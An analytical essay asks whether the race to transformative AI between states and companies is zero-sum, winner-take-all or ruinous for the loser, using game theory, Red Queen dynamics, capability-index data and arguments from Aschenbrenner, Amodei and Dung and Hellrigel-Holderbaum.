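# Is the race to transformative AI a zero-sum contest in which the loser loses everything?

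## What does it mean to call the AI race zero-sum?

The AI race is the competition among states and companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and above all to be the first to build AI powerful enough to upset the balance of power. The main states are the United States and China, and the companies include the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Many of the people involved speak of a contest that somebody will win. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first, and in 2025 the White House included the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite both in *Against racing to AGI* as examples of the view that a nation should race out of self-interest.

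The goal of the race goes by several names. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be at least comparable to the industrial revolution's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the former US diplomat Max Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that no definition is universally accepted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, require AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans.

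"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Unlike the other three terms, which describe a machine, it describes a relation between competitors. AI could transform the economy as thoroughly as steam did without giving anyone such an advantage, if the rivals had systems nearly as good.

### Four claims in one word

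People who call this competition a race may mean any of four things. One is that the rivals' interests are exactly opposed, which is the zero-sum claim. Another is that whoever arrives first takes the whole prize, which makes the contest winner-take-all. A third is that the loser loses everything, including its independence or its existence. The fourth is that each competitor must keep advancing just to hold its place, which is called a Red Queen race after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

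People usually make these claims together. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, quotes two advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being "months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and the commentator Hunter Ash says, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Critics combine the claims too. Scott seems to treat them as one idea when he objects, in a single sentence, to the race as a product of "winner-takes-all capitalism" and as a zero-sum game.

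Zero-sum, winner-take-all and total loss are separate ideas. Chess is zero-sum because the players' interests are exactly opposed, yet the loser keeps everything he owned before the game. A patent race is winner-take-all because the runner-up gets no patent, but the runner-up's other business continues. The race is also not zero-sum, since both firms would prefer to run it at the same odds on half the budget. A war can destroy the defeated state and leave the victor bankrupt, so one side can lose everything without the other gaining much.

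The Red Queen claim is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Writing in TIME in 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace described the classic arms race, in which two sides spend more and more on weapons, neither gains on the other, and a side that stopped would lose. If such a race never ends, it has no final winner or loser, though a competitor may drop out exhausted.

Scott doubts that the AI race has a finish line. He argues that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, whereas AI development is continuous and AGI may be realised gradually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a race by definition needs a goal state (there is no "GDP race", they note) and that only a decisive strategic advantage could plausibly serve as one here. Without such an advantage, they add, losing would be much less bad, because the winner could not dominate the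 other nations and they might catch up in time. The claim that the loser loses everything therefore assumes that the leader's AI would be powerful enough to make that dominance possible.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked who won the races for electricity, the car and the computer. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three technologies. He allowed that nuclear weapons were different, since a country either had them or did not, and that AI might be too if it could improve itself very suddenly past some threshold. His examples show that a transformative technology need not have a winner who takes everything, which is some reason to ask why AI would have one, but they don't settle whether it will.

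### The test for a zero-sum game

In game theory, a two-player game is zero-sum if the players' utilities, the numbers that express their preferences over outcomes, add up to zero in every outcome. The players therefore have what the economist Michael Bacharach calls "exactly opposed preferences", and they have nothing to cooperate about (Bacharach (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games*). If the AI race were like this, a treaty, a hotline or shared safety research would be pointless, because anything that helped one side would hurt the other.

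A game is not zero-sum if one possible outcome is better for both players than another. Comparing the winner's gain with the loser's loss doesn't work as a test, because utilities have no natural unit or zero, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if the choices match. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, every outcome sums to 1. If Alice's scores are then multiplied by 100, some outcomes sum to 100 and others to 1, but the players' preferences are unchanged, so the game is the same.

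Take a race between A and B that can end in only two ways:

| Outcome | Utility to A | Utility to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1 | −1 |
| B wins | −1 | 1 |

This game is zero-sum. It stays zero-sum if A dreads defeat and we write −100 in place of A's −1, since with two outcomes the numbers record only which of them A prefers. Now add a third outcome:

| Outcome | Utility to A | Utility to B |
|---|---|---|
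| A wins | 1 | −1 |
| B wins | −1 | 1 |
| Both ruined | −10 | −10 |

B doesn't want A to win, but A and B would each prefer that to mutual ruin, so the game is no longer zero-sum. An outcome that benefits both, worth 2 to each, say, would also stop the game from being zero-sum, since both would prefer it to either victory.

Even if each side regarded defeat as no better than shared ruin, the race would not be zero-sum. Both sides would prefer a coin flip to decide the winner over certain ruin, and in a zero-sum game no option is better for both sides than another. If the two rivals had the same payoffs, the race would be zero-sum only if each thought shared ruin exactly as good as even odds of victory and defeat.

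That coin-flip shows that the test has to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes, which matters for races because nobody knows beforehand who will win. Suppose that victory is worth 10 to each side, defeat −30, and the status quo, in which neither builds the technology, 0. The two sides rank any two of these outcomes in opposite order. For example, A prefers its own victory to the status quo, while B prefers the status quo to A's victory. But a race at even odds is worth −10 to each, so both would rather keep the status quo, and their interests are not perfectly opposed.

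If two players' preferences are exactly opposed, including their preferences over gambles, their game is zero-sum once the utilities are rescaled. If victory is worth 1 to each player and defeat 0, and A is indifferent between some other outcome and a 70 per cent chance of winning, then that outcome is worth 0.7 to A. B must be indifferent between the same two things, and since the gamble gives B a 30 per cent chance of winning, the outcome is worth 0.3 to B. The two values add up to 1, as they do for every outcome by the same reasoning, so subtracting a constant makes the total zero. The proof is this easy when the players' preferences are opposed over every lottery on outcomes. It is much harder when the only gambles are those the players create by randomising their own moves independently. Robert Aumann, among others, had asserted the result for that case without printing a proof, and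 *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, supplied two.

In the example with the status quo, each side would need a 75 per cent chance of winning before it was willing to race. In a zero-sum game, these two figures would add up to 100 per cent, but here they add up to 150. If victory had been worth 10 and defeat −10, each side would have needed a 50 per cent chance, and the game would have been zero-sum. So the contest is not zero-sum if both sides think losing would be much worse than winning would be good, and if not racing is a possible outcome. Yet in public debate, people often stress how much worse losing would be to show how fierce the contest is.

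Much of the loose use of "zero-sum" comes from counting resources, whereas game theory counts utilities. Theft only moves money from one person to another, but it may leave the two together far worse off or better off in every way they care about. One remedy, raised in the discussion below *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, is to say what the contest is zero-sum *in*. The AI race is zero-sum in rank, since only one competitor can be first, but that does not make it zero-sum in security, wealth or survival.

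The number of players also matters, because any two-player game, however much the players' interests align, becomes zero-sum if we add a third player whose payoff is minus the sum of theirs. The AI race involves several states and a dozen companies, so even if it were zero-sum overall, two of them could still gain by working together.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Most serious arguments about the race use one of two games, and neither is zero-sum. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised it in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row; the story about prisoners came afterwards. In the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing, each side either refrains or races, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff:

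| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by refraining. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. Only the order of the payoffs matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever each player ranks defecting alone first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third and cooperating alone last.

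People who argue for racing on these grounds accept that both sides would be better off if neither raced, so they have given up the claim that the race is zero-sum. They argue instead that the two sides cannot reach that outcome. This position is easier to defend than the claim that no such outcome exists. It is also open to a practical reply, because inspections or penalties might change the payoffs.

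In the stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The decisive change from the prisoner's dilemma is that cooperating with a cooperator now beats defecting against one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the AI race looks like this once one counts the dangers of haste, the doubts about a decisive advantage and the benefits of cooperation:

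| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best to match whatever B does. The two stable results are that both refrain or both race, and both sides prefer to refrain, but they have to trust each other to do so. The trust required depends on the payoffs. With these payoffs, A should refrain if it thinks the chance that B will refrain is better than one in three. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so the chance has to be better than three in four, and a hunter with no idea what his partner will do should settle for the hare. A stag hunt can therefore end in a race that neither side wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their numbers represent little more than an order of preference, so the one-in-three figure should not be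 read as an estimate about real governments.

The main disagreement is over which table fits the AI race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a large enough chance of losing control of the AI turns the first game into the second.

The choice of game also affects how cautious a player should be. In a zero-sum game, it makes sense to expect the worst from an opponent, whose only aim is to keep your score down. But a rational opponent in a stag hunt may be happy to see you do well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A government that expects the worst from its rival in a stag hunt will race unnecessarily.

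### Racing, and having reason to race

We can't infer any of this from how the competitors behave. They are moving fast and say they are racing, but that doesn't establish that there is a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing aggressively in a place where every prize goes to whoever wins at checkers. However much chess they play, they are not in a chess tournament, and if they want to win a tournament, they are making a mistake.

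The fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that doing so is their best selfish strategy. Grace cares about the difference because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and giving up on agreements with rivals, who they say won't budge because of their incentives. Both justifications depend on the incentives being those of a race. Her title refers to a further doubt about whether the prize is a treasure or a horse full of enemy soldiers.

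The chess analogy is slightly too simple. At her imaginary tournament, the prizes go to the checkers players whatever anyone else does. In a stag hunt, the payoffs are also fixed, but each side's best move depends on what the other does, so seeing a rival race is a reason to race. That reason is weaker than it looks, because the rival may be racing only because it sees the other side racing, and would stop if it could be sure that the other side would stop too.

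## Is the race one in which everyone runs to stay in place?

If competitors race mainly because their rivals are racing, they may all work harder and harder without anyone getting ahead. This is called a Red Queen race, after a scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871) in which Alice and the Queen run as fast as they can and end up where they began. The Queen tells Alice that here "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place", and that to get anywhere else you must run at least twice as fast.

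### From species to companies

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the scene in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Within a given group, such as the ammonites or the mammals, old lineages seemed to be just as likely to die out as new ones. If lineages die out at a constant proportional rate δ, N₀e^(−δt) of the original N₀ remain after time t, and half are gone after (ln 2)/δ, however long they had already lasted. This is odd if natural selection improves species, because an old lineage has had more time to improve. Van Valen's answer was that its enemies and competitors had been improving too. When foxes and rabbits both get faster, each makes life harder for the other, so neither becomes any safer.

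Van Valen wrote in his 1973 paper that "to a good approximation, each species is part of a zero-sum game" (quoted in OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen*). He later gave a reason in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*: the energy available to a set of interacting organisms is roughly constant, so one of them can have more only if others have less.

Two other biologists, Vermeij and Roopnarine, dispute this in *Reining in the Red Queen* (2013). They built a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. They also argued that species that help one another can make an ecosystem more productive, so the pool of resources can grow.

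Even a fixed pool doesn't make the whole contest zero-sum. In *The Red Queen Principle*, Heylighen (1993) describes a forest whose trees grow taller and taller. On average they gather as much sunlight as before, but they use much more of their resources to grow tall. The competition for sunlight is zero-sum, yet every tree would do better if all of them were half as tall.

In the 1990s organisation theorists applied the idea to companies. A company under competitive pressure looks for ways to improve, and if it finds some, its rivals have to start looking too. The theorists tested this on the failure rates of banks in Illinois and found a Red Queen effect. Recent competition made a bank stronger, but what it had learned in the distant past could harm it, because it had become good at things that no longer mattered. This process can also change the ranking of companies, and if some learn faster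 than others, competition can widen the differences between them.

The blog essay *The Red Queen Runs, The Red King Waits*, which offers an analogy but no data, explicitly applies the image of running to stay in place to AI, describing nations sprinting to preserve their GDP and companies accelerating to defend their market share. It also describes the "Red King" effect, in which the slower-adapting partner in a cooperative relationship ends up with the larger share of the benefits, and expresses the hope that humanity might be that partner in its relationship with AI.

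Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes a similar but more formal argument without relying on Carroll. He starts with Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would be working 15 hours a week by the end of the century. Productivity has since risen about eightfold, yet people work roughly twice the hours Keynes expected. Dasdan attributes this to competition, because a firm that used its productivity gains to shorten hours would lose ground to rivals that used theirs to increase output. He thinks AI developers face the same problem, and that this is why they warn about the dangers of AI and speed up anyway. The paper is preliminary, and he wrote it with the help of AI, so its theorems and its index of "tragedy" need outside checking.

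If the Red Queen view is right about the AI companies, their effort and costs will keep rising, their relative positions will hardly change, and no company will be able to slow down alone.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

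That is a count of models, not companies, so it includes changes in which a company stayed in front by overtaking its own model. A later table from Epoch AI, which runs into August 2026, also contains 17 changes of lead, and in eight of them OpenAI overtook one of its own models. Between 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead, an OpenAI model was in front on 80 per cent of the days, an Anthropic model on 15 per cent and a Google DeepMind model on 5 per cent. Google DeepMind's two spells in the lead lasted 16 and 23 days.

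Some of the changes are also too small to trust. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in this table, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. In the edition that Epoch AI published with its finding about GPT-4, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.

How far each company is behind the leader is more informative than which company leads. The next table compares the companies' best released models on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 came out, and on 2 August 2026, using scores from Epoch AI's later edition. Moonshot is the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and xAI is Elon Musk's company.

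| Company | Points behind the leader, 2025 | Points behind the leader, 2026 | Points gained in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| xAI | 3.1 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.2 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Alibaba | 5.2 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic | 5.6 | 0 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek | 8.0 | 8.1 | 12.4 |
| Moonshot | 9.4 | 5.2 | 16.8 |
| Meta | 17.0 | 8.2 | 21.3 |

DeepSeek fits Carroll's scene almost perfectly, because it gained 12 points and still finished the year as far behind as it started. Alibaba did much the same. But Anthropic went from fifth place to first and xAI from second to last, though the bottom four are too close together for their order to mean much. So the prediction that relative positions hardly change is wrong for several companies.

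The idea that everyone runs to stay in place is more accurate as a prediction about the companies as a group. No company pulled far ahead of the others. Excluding Meta, which caught up from a long way back, the gap between the first company and the last narrowed only slightly, from 9.4 points to 8.6.

The lags between larger groups have also persisted. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Outsiders therefore get something close to the leaders' technology fairly soon, whoever is leading.

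### What the running costs

Dasdan observes that investment in AI has grown rapidly even as warnings have multiplied. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is one way to see what individual companies get for their effort. It measures cost imperfectly because it omits salaries and failed experiments, and because chips get cheaper.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations for the May 2025 version of R1 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, released in April 2026. At release, R1 was about 5 points behind the leading model, and V4-Pro was about 12 points behind. DeepSeek fell further behind despite using more than twice as much computation, though it closed some of the added gap with another model in July.

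Using more compute than a rival also doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4 is more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

The field has sped up. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024. Since September 2024 the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year. This fits the Red Queen view, but rivalry may not be the main cause. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A monopolist with the same technique might have sped up too.

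The AI companies differ most from Heylighen's trees in what they compete for. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues rose together. If customers had a fixed sum to spend on AI, Anthropic could have grown only by taking business from its rivals, just as a tree can get more light only by shading its neighbours. The joint growth looks more like the ecosystems of Vermeij and Roopnarine, in which competitors can increase the resources they compete for. The two companies still compete over market share, which always adds up to 100 per cent, but a company that only keeps its share of a growing market still increases its revenue.

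This growth may come at the expense of outsiders, for example if customers spend less on staff or on other software. Revenue also isn't profit. If the cost of keeping up rises as fast as sales, the companies may end up like the trees after all, larger but no more profitable. And today's sales of chatbots and coding tools are weak evidence about whether companies could share a much larger prize later. Still, rising revenues are evidence against the idea that the companies are already fighting over a fixed sum.

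### Can a company slow down alone?

In December 2025 Dasdan wrote that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which seemed to support his claim. But later that year OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after safety incidents.

These pauses are awkward for Dasdan's theory as well as for his summary of the facts. He lists five conditions that together produce a failure to coordinate:

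- several independent actors are involved;
- each has two options, one of which harms the others;
- the harmful option pays better for each actor whatever the rest do;
- all of them would prefer universal restraint to universal harm;
- and nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

A company that stops part of its training without a promise from its rivals to do the same must think that stopping is better for it than carrying on. It may fear an accident, or how governments and customers would react to another one. In either case the third condition fails, and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma for as long as the company prefers to stop.

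The second condition is also too simple, because companies have more than two options. They can halt one training run and continue another, or stop training while they keep selling existing models. The Red Queen view is most plausible as a claim about stopping everything for a long time, which nobody tried in 2026.

The pauses also did not clearly show that a company can slow down alone. Two of the leading companies paused in the same year, and a company loses less by stopping if its closest rival stops too. It is hard to tell from the rankings whether other companies gained, because a ranking made during a pause measures models that had finished training beforehand.

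The index allows a rough estimate of how long a leader could pause without losing its place among the leaders. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's best model was 4.4 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot had gained 16.8 points over the previous year. If OpenAI had released nothing new and Moonshot had kept up that pace, Moonshot would have drawn level in about three months. Given the margins of error, it could have taken anywhere from a couple of weeks to half a year, and Moonshot may have had a better model that it had not yet released. Still, the central estimate suggests that OpenAI could have paused for a few weeks and remained among the leaders, though it would have lost some ground to Anthropic.

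This helps explain why Anthropic would withdraw a pledge to pause and then pause anyway. A company that pledges to pause commits itself before it knows how close its rivals will be. If it waits to decide, it can consider how far ahead it is, how long the pause will last and whether anyone else is stopping.

Van Valen concluded that natural selection mostly favours strategies with the best average result over short periods, and strategies with the least bad worst case over long ones. If the Red Queen race really has no finish, staying in it matters more than being ahead in any particular month, which gives competitors a reason for caution as well as for speed. A company that expects to compete for decades might sensibly give up a few weeks' progress to avoid a disaster that would put it out of business.

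### A finish line somewhere ahead

The index's record is evidence against the claim that the winner takes all. A company that leads for seven weeks gains very little, and one that falls behind can come back, as Anthropic did.

Some people reconcile that claim with the Red Queen view by supposing that the race continues until AI reaches a certain threshold, and then ends. The threshold they usually propose is AI that can automate AI research, because the company that had it might improve its systems faster than its rivals could keep up. On this view, Scott is right that AI development has so far been continuous, but the past is a poor guide to what happens at the threshold.

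This view explains why a company would spend so much on a lead that lasts only a few weeks. Nobody knows where the finish line is, so a company that wants to cross it first has to stay near the front all the time. The view is also hard to test, because we would expect the lead to keep changing hands whether there is no finish line or the companies just haven't reached it yet.

Even if nobody knows where the finish line is, one company can be the clear favourite in a race whose leading model changes every seven weeks. Suppose the line had been somewhere between GPT-4's score of 126.2 and Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, with every score equally likely. If it had been at 140, OpenAI would have won with o1, and at 144, Google DeepMind would have won with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each company's chance of winning is the share of that range it was the first to cover. From the records in Epoch AI's table,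 that is 81 per cent for OpenAI, 13 per cent for Google DeepMind and 6 per cent for Anthropic. This calculation is about the past, and nobody has shown that any score on the index corresponds to the automation of research.

The finish line also changes how much a leader risks by pausing. Without one, a leader that stops for a month loses about a month's progress, whenever it stops. With one, the risk depends on how near the leader thinks the line is. Suppose the leader stops for a month, and a rival that was level with it is first to cover the next 1.2 points, which is a month's progress at the recent pace. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 60 points, the pause gives the rival a 2 per cent chance of winning everything. If the leader is sure that the line is within the next 6 points, the chance is 20 per cent.

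So if the companies believe in such a threshold, we should expect them to be less willing to pause the closer they think they are to it. The companies that paused in 2026 either didn't think it was only weeks away, or thought carrying on was so dangerous that pausing was worth the risk of losing.

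## Why do some people think the loser would lose everything?

The main argument for total loss starts from AI becoming able to automate AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe as reportedly influential in US policy circles. Aschenbrenner argues that whoever gets to superintelligence first could turn a lead of a few years, or perhaps even a few months, into complete dominance over everyone else.

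### From months to decades

A company whose AI could do its researchers' jobs could run a huge number of copies at once. The copies would design better AI, which would do the research even faster, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner expects vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

Such AI could work on every other technology too. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest humans, inventing things day and night. He thinks they could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade.

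Superintelligence could turn a short lead into a wide gap by speeding up technological progress. If it made a country's technology advance ten times as fast, and the United States got it two years before China, the United States would make 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace before China's progress sped up.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Yet the coalition destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantage came from impressive but far from all-powerful technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better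 sensors.

Many experts consider a tenfold acceleration plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of them gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

The American lead may be shorter than two years. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Six months at ten times the old pace would bring only five years of progress, though at 40 times the old pace it would bring 20.

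Aschenbrenner makes a different argument about leads this short. In a very rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI roughly as clever as people from AI that is far cleverer. The leader might then be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them, even before building any new weapons. He calls this "plausible", but says without hedging that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance.

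He also expects robots to take over physical work, after which the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3, the first is about ten times as large after a decade. But that assumes the slower country never gets the same technology. If it also starts growing by 30 per cent a year, but one year after the leader, the leader's economy will stay about a quarter larger.

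So a head start gives lasting dominance only if the leader uses it to stop its rivals from catching up. Aschenbrenner argues that the leader could use its superior technology to disarm them, even of their nuclear weapons, without many casualties of its own. A disarmed country could then rebuild only if the leader let it.

### What defeat would mean

Yet Aschenbrenner doesn't think every loser would lose everything. He thinks that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. China would lose the race but keep its government, and it might be richer than before. But it could no longer refuse American demands, and it would depend on American goodwill to keep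 what it still had.

He doesn't count on the same goodwill from the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), though he allows that it might behave responsibly. He concludes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all". The winner would have power over everything the loser has, so how much the loser actually loses depends on who wins.

Others are less careful. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the first mover's advantage as nearly infinite and "fatal for the loser", and treats defeat as the end of a state's sovereignty. US senator Jim Banks said in March 2026 that if the Chinese won, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Sen. Banks, *Sen. Banks on AI*, 2026).

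Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a view closer to Aschenbrenner's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described an AI system as a "country of geniuses" and argued, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting such AI before authoritarian states do. After DeepSeek released a surprisingly good model in January 2025, he called for limits on access to chips to keep China from taking a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. He thought that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO predicts a bipolar world*, so he was describing permanent dominance as a possibility, not predicting it.

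By September 2026 Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building its successors. If he is right, the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument has begun. But Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because projects associated with the CCP would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

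That conclusion is less obvious than "race as fast as possible", and Aschenbrenner partly shares it. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can "cash in" some of it, for example by delaying for six months to make sure its AI is safe. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, Amodei similarly said that if the two countries are neck and neck, each will find it rational to keep going.

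Most official American statements don't claim that the loser would lose everything. The White House's plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Like the congressional commission's proposal of 2024, this is a call to win, and a country can have good reasons to want to win even if it would survive losing. In the foreword to the plan, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, said that Americans should not accept a world in which China could outcompete them and "reap the economic and military benefits".

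TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, as saying that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen." Without an intelligence explosion, it is hard to see how a lead of months could become a gap of decades. Officials who doubt there will be an explosion can still fear a richer and better-armed China, but they have little reason to expect the United States to lose everything.

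Trump's statements in 2026 are hard to classify. On 14 September he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds like winner-take-all, but he didn't say what would happen to everyone else. The same day he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and predicted that AI and data centres would drive more economic development than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet, in posts collected in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026). Many countries without oil have grown rich by buying it, so the comparison suggests that a country could lose the AI race and still prosper. A week later he declared that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader, as Datoc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*.

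### Why the view favours racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, find four assumptions beneath the case for it:

- it is technically feasible to build AGI soon;
- whoever controls AGI while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage;
- a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage;
- some other actor is racing to AGI, or probably will.

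A government would feel no urgency if it expected AGI in 2080 or had no rival. People fear total loss when they believe both that the winner could dominate everyone and that this particular winner's domination would be disastrous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage and that the rivals are racing, but they first grant all four assumptions to answer the view on its own terms.

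The result is the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a race between the two sides 2, and holding back while the rival races 0, which stands for living under the rival's dominance. If p is the chance that the rival races, racing is worth 4 − 2p and holding back is worth 3 − 3p:

| Chance that the rival races | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
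| 0% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

Racing is better by 1 + p, so the more a government suspects its rival, the more it gains by racing.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty could not overcome this temptation. He contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals but each kept thousands of weapons. If one side had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it. With AI, he argues, a side that secretly raced ahead for a few months might gain a decisive advantage, so neither side could safely trust the other.

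Racing would be the better choice in this table even if the loser lost much less. A mutual race is worth 2, so racing would still dominate if holding back alone were worth 1.9. The belief in total loss matters more when people think racing is dangerous. To account for risks such as nuclear war and loss of control over AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing still dominates, since 1 is better than 0. But if falling behind were only a serious disadvantage, worth 1.5, a government that expected its rival to race would do better to hold back. So the fear of losing everything can keep two governments racing even after both understand the danger.

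Supporters of racing have two reasons to think a mutual race is not so bad. One is that AI that did what its makers intended could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delay would postpone those benefits. The other is that safety researchers need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI down might slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many of the dangers are political, and that better AI doesn't by itself produce an agreement between China and the United States or stop a bad actor from getting hold of it.

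Whatever the table implies, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure whether a government should race if it is certain that its rival will.

### A dictatorship that could not fall

Besides the argument from national self-interest, there is a moral argument that a country should race because its victory would be much better for the world than its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this argument is harder to support, since every country has an interest in its own security, but not every country's victory would be good for everyone else.

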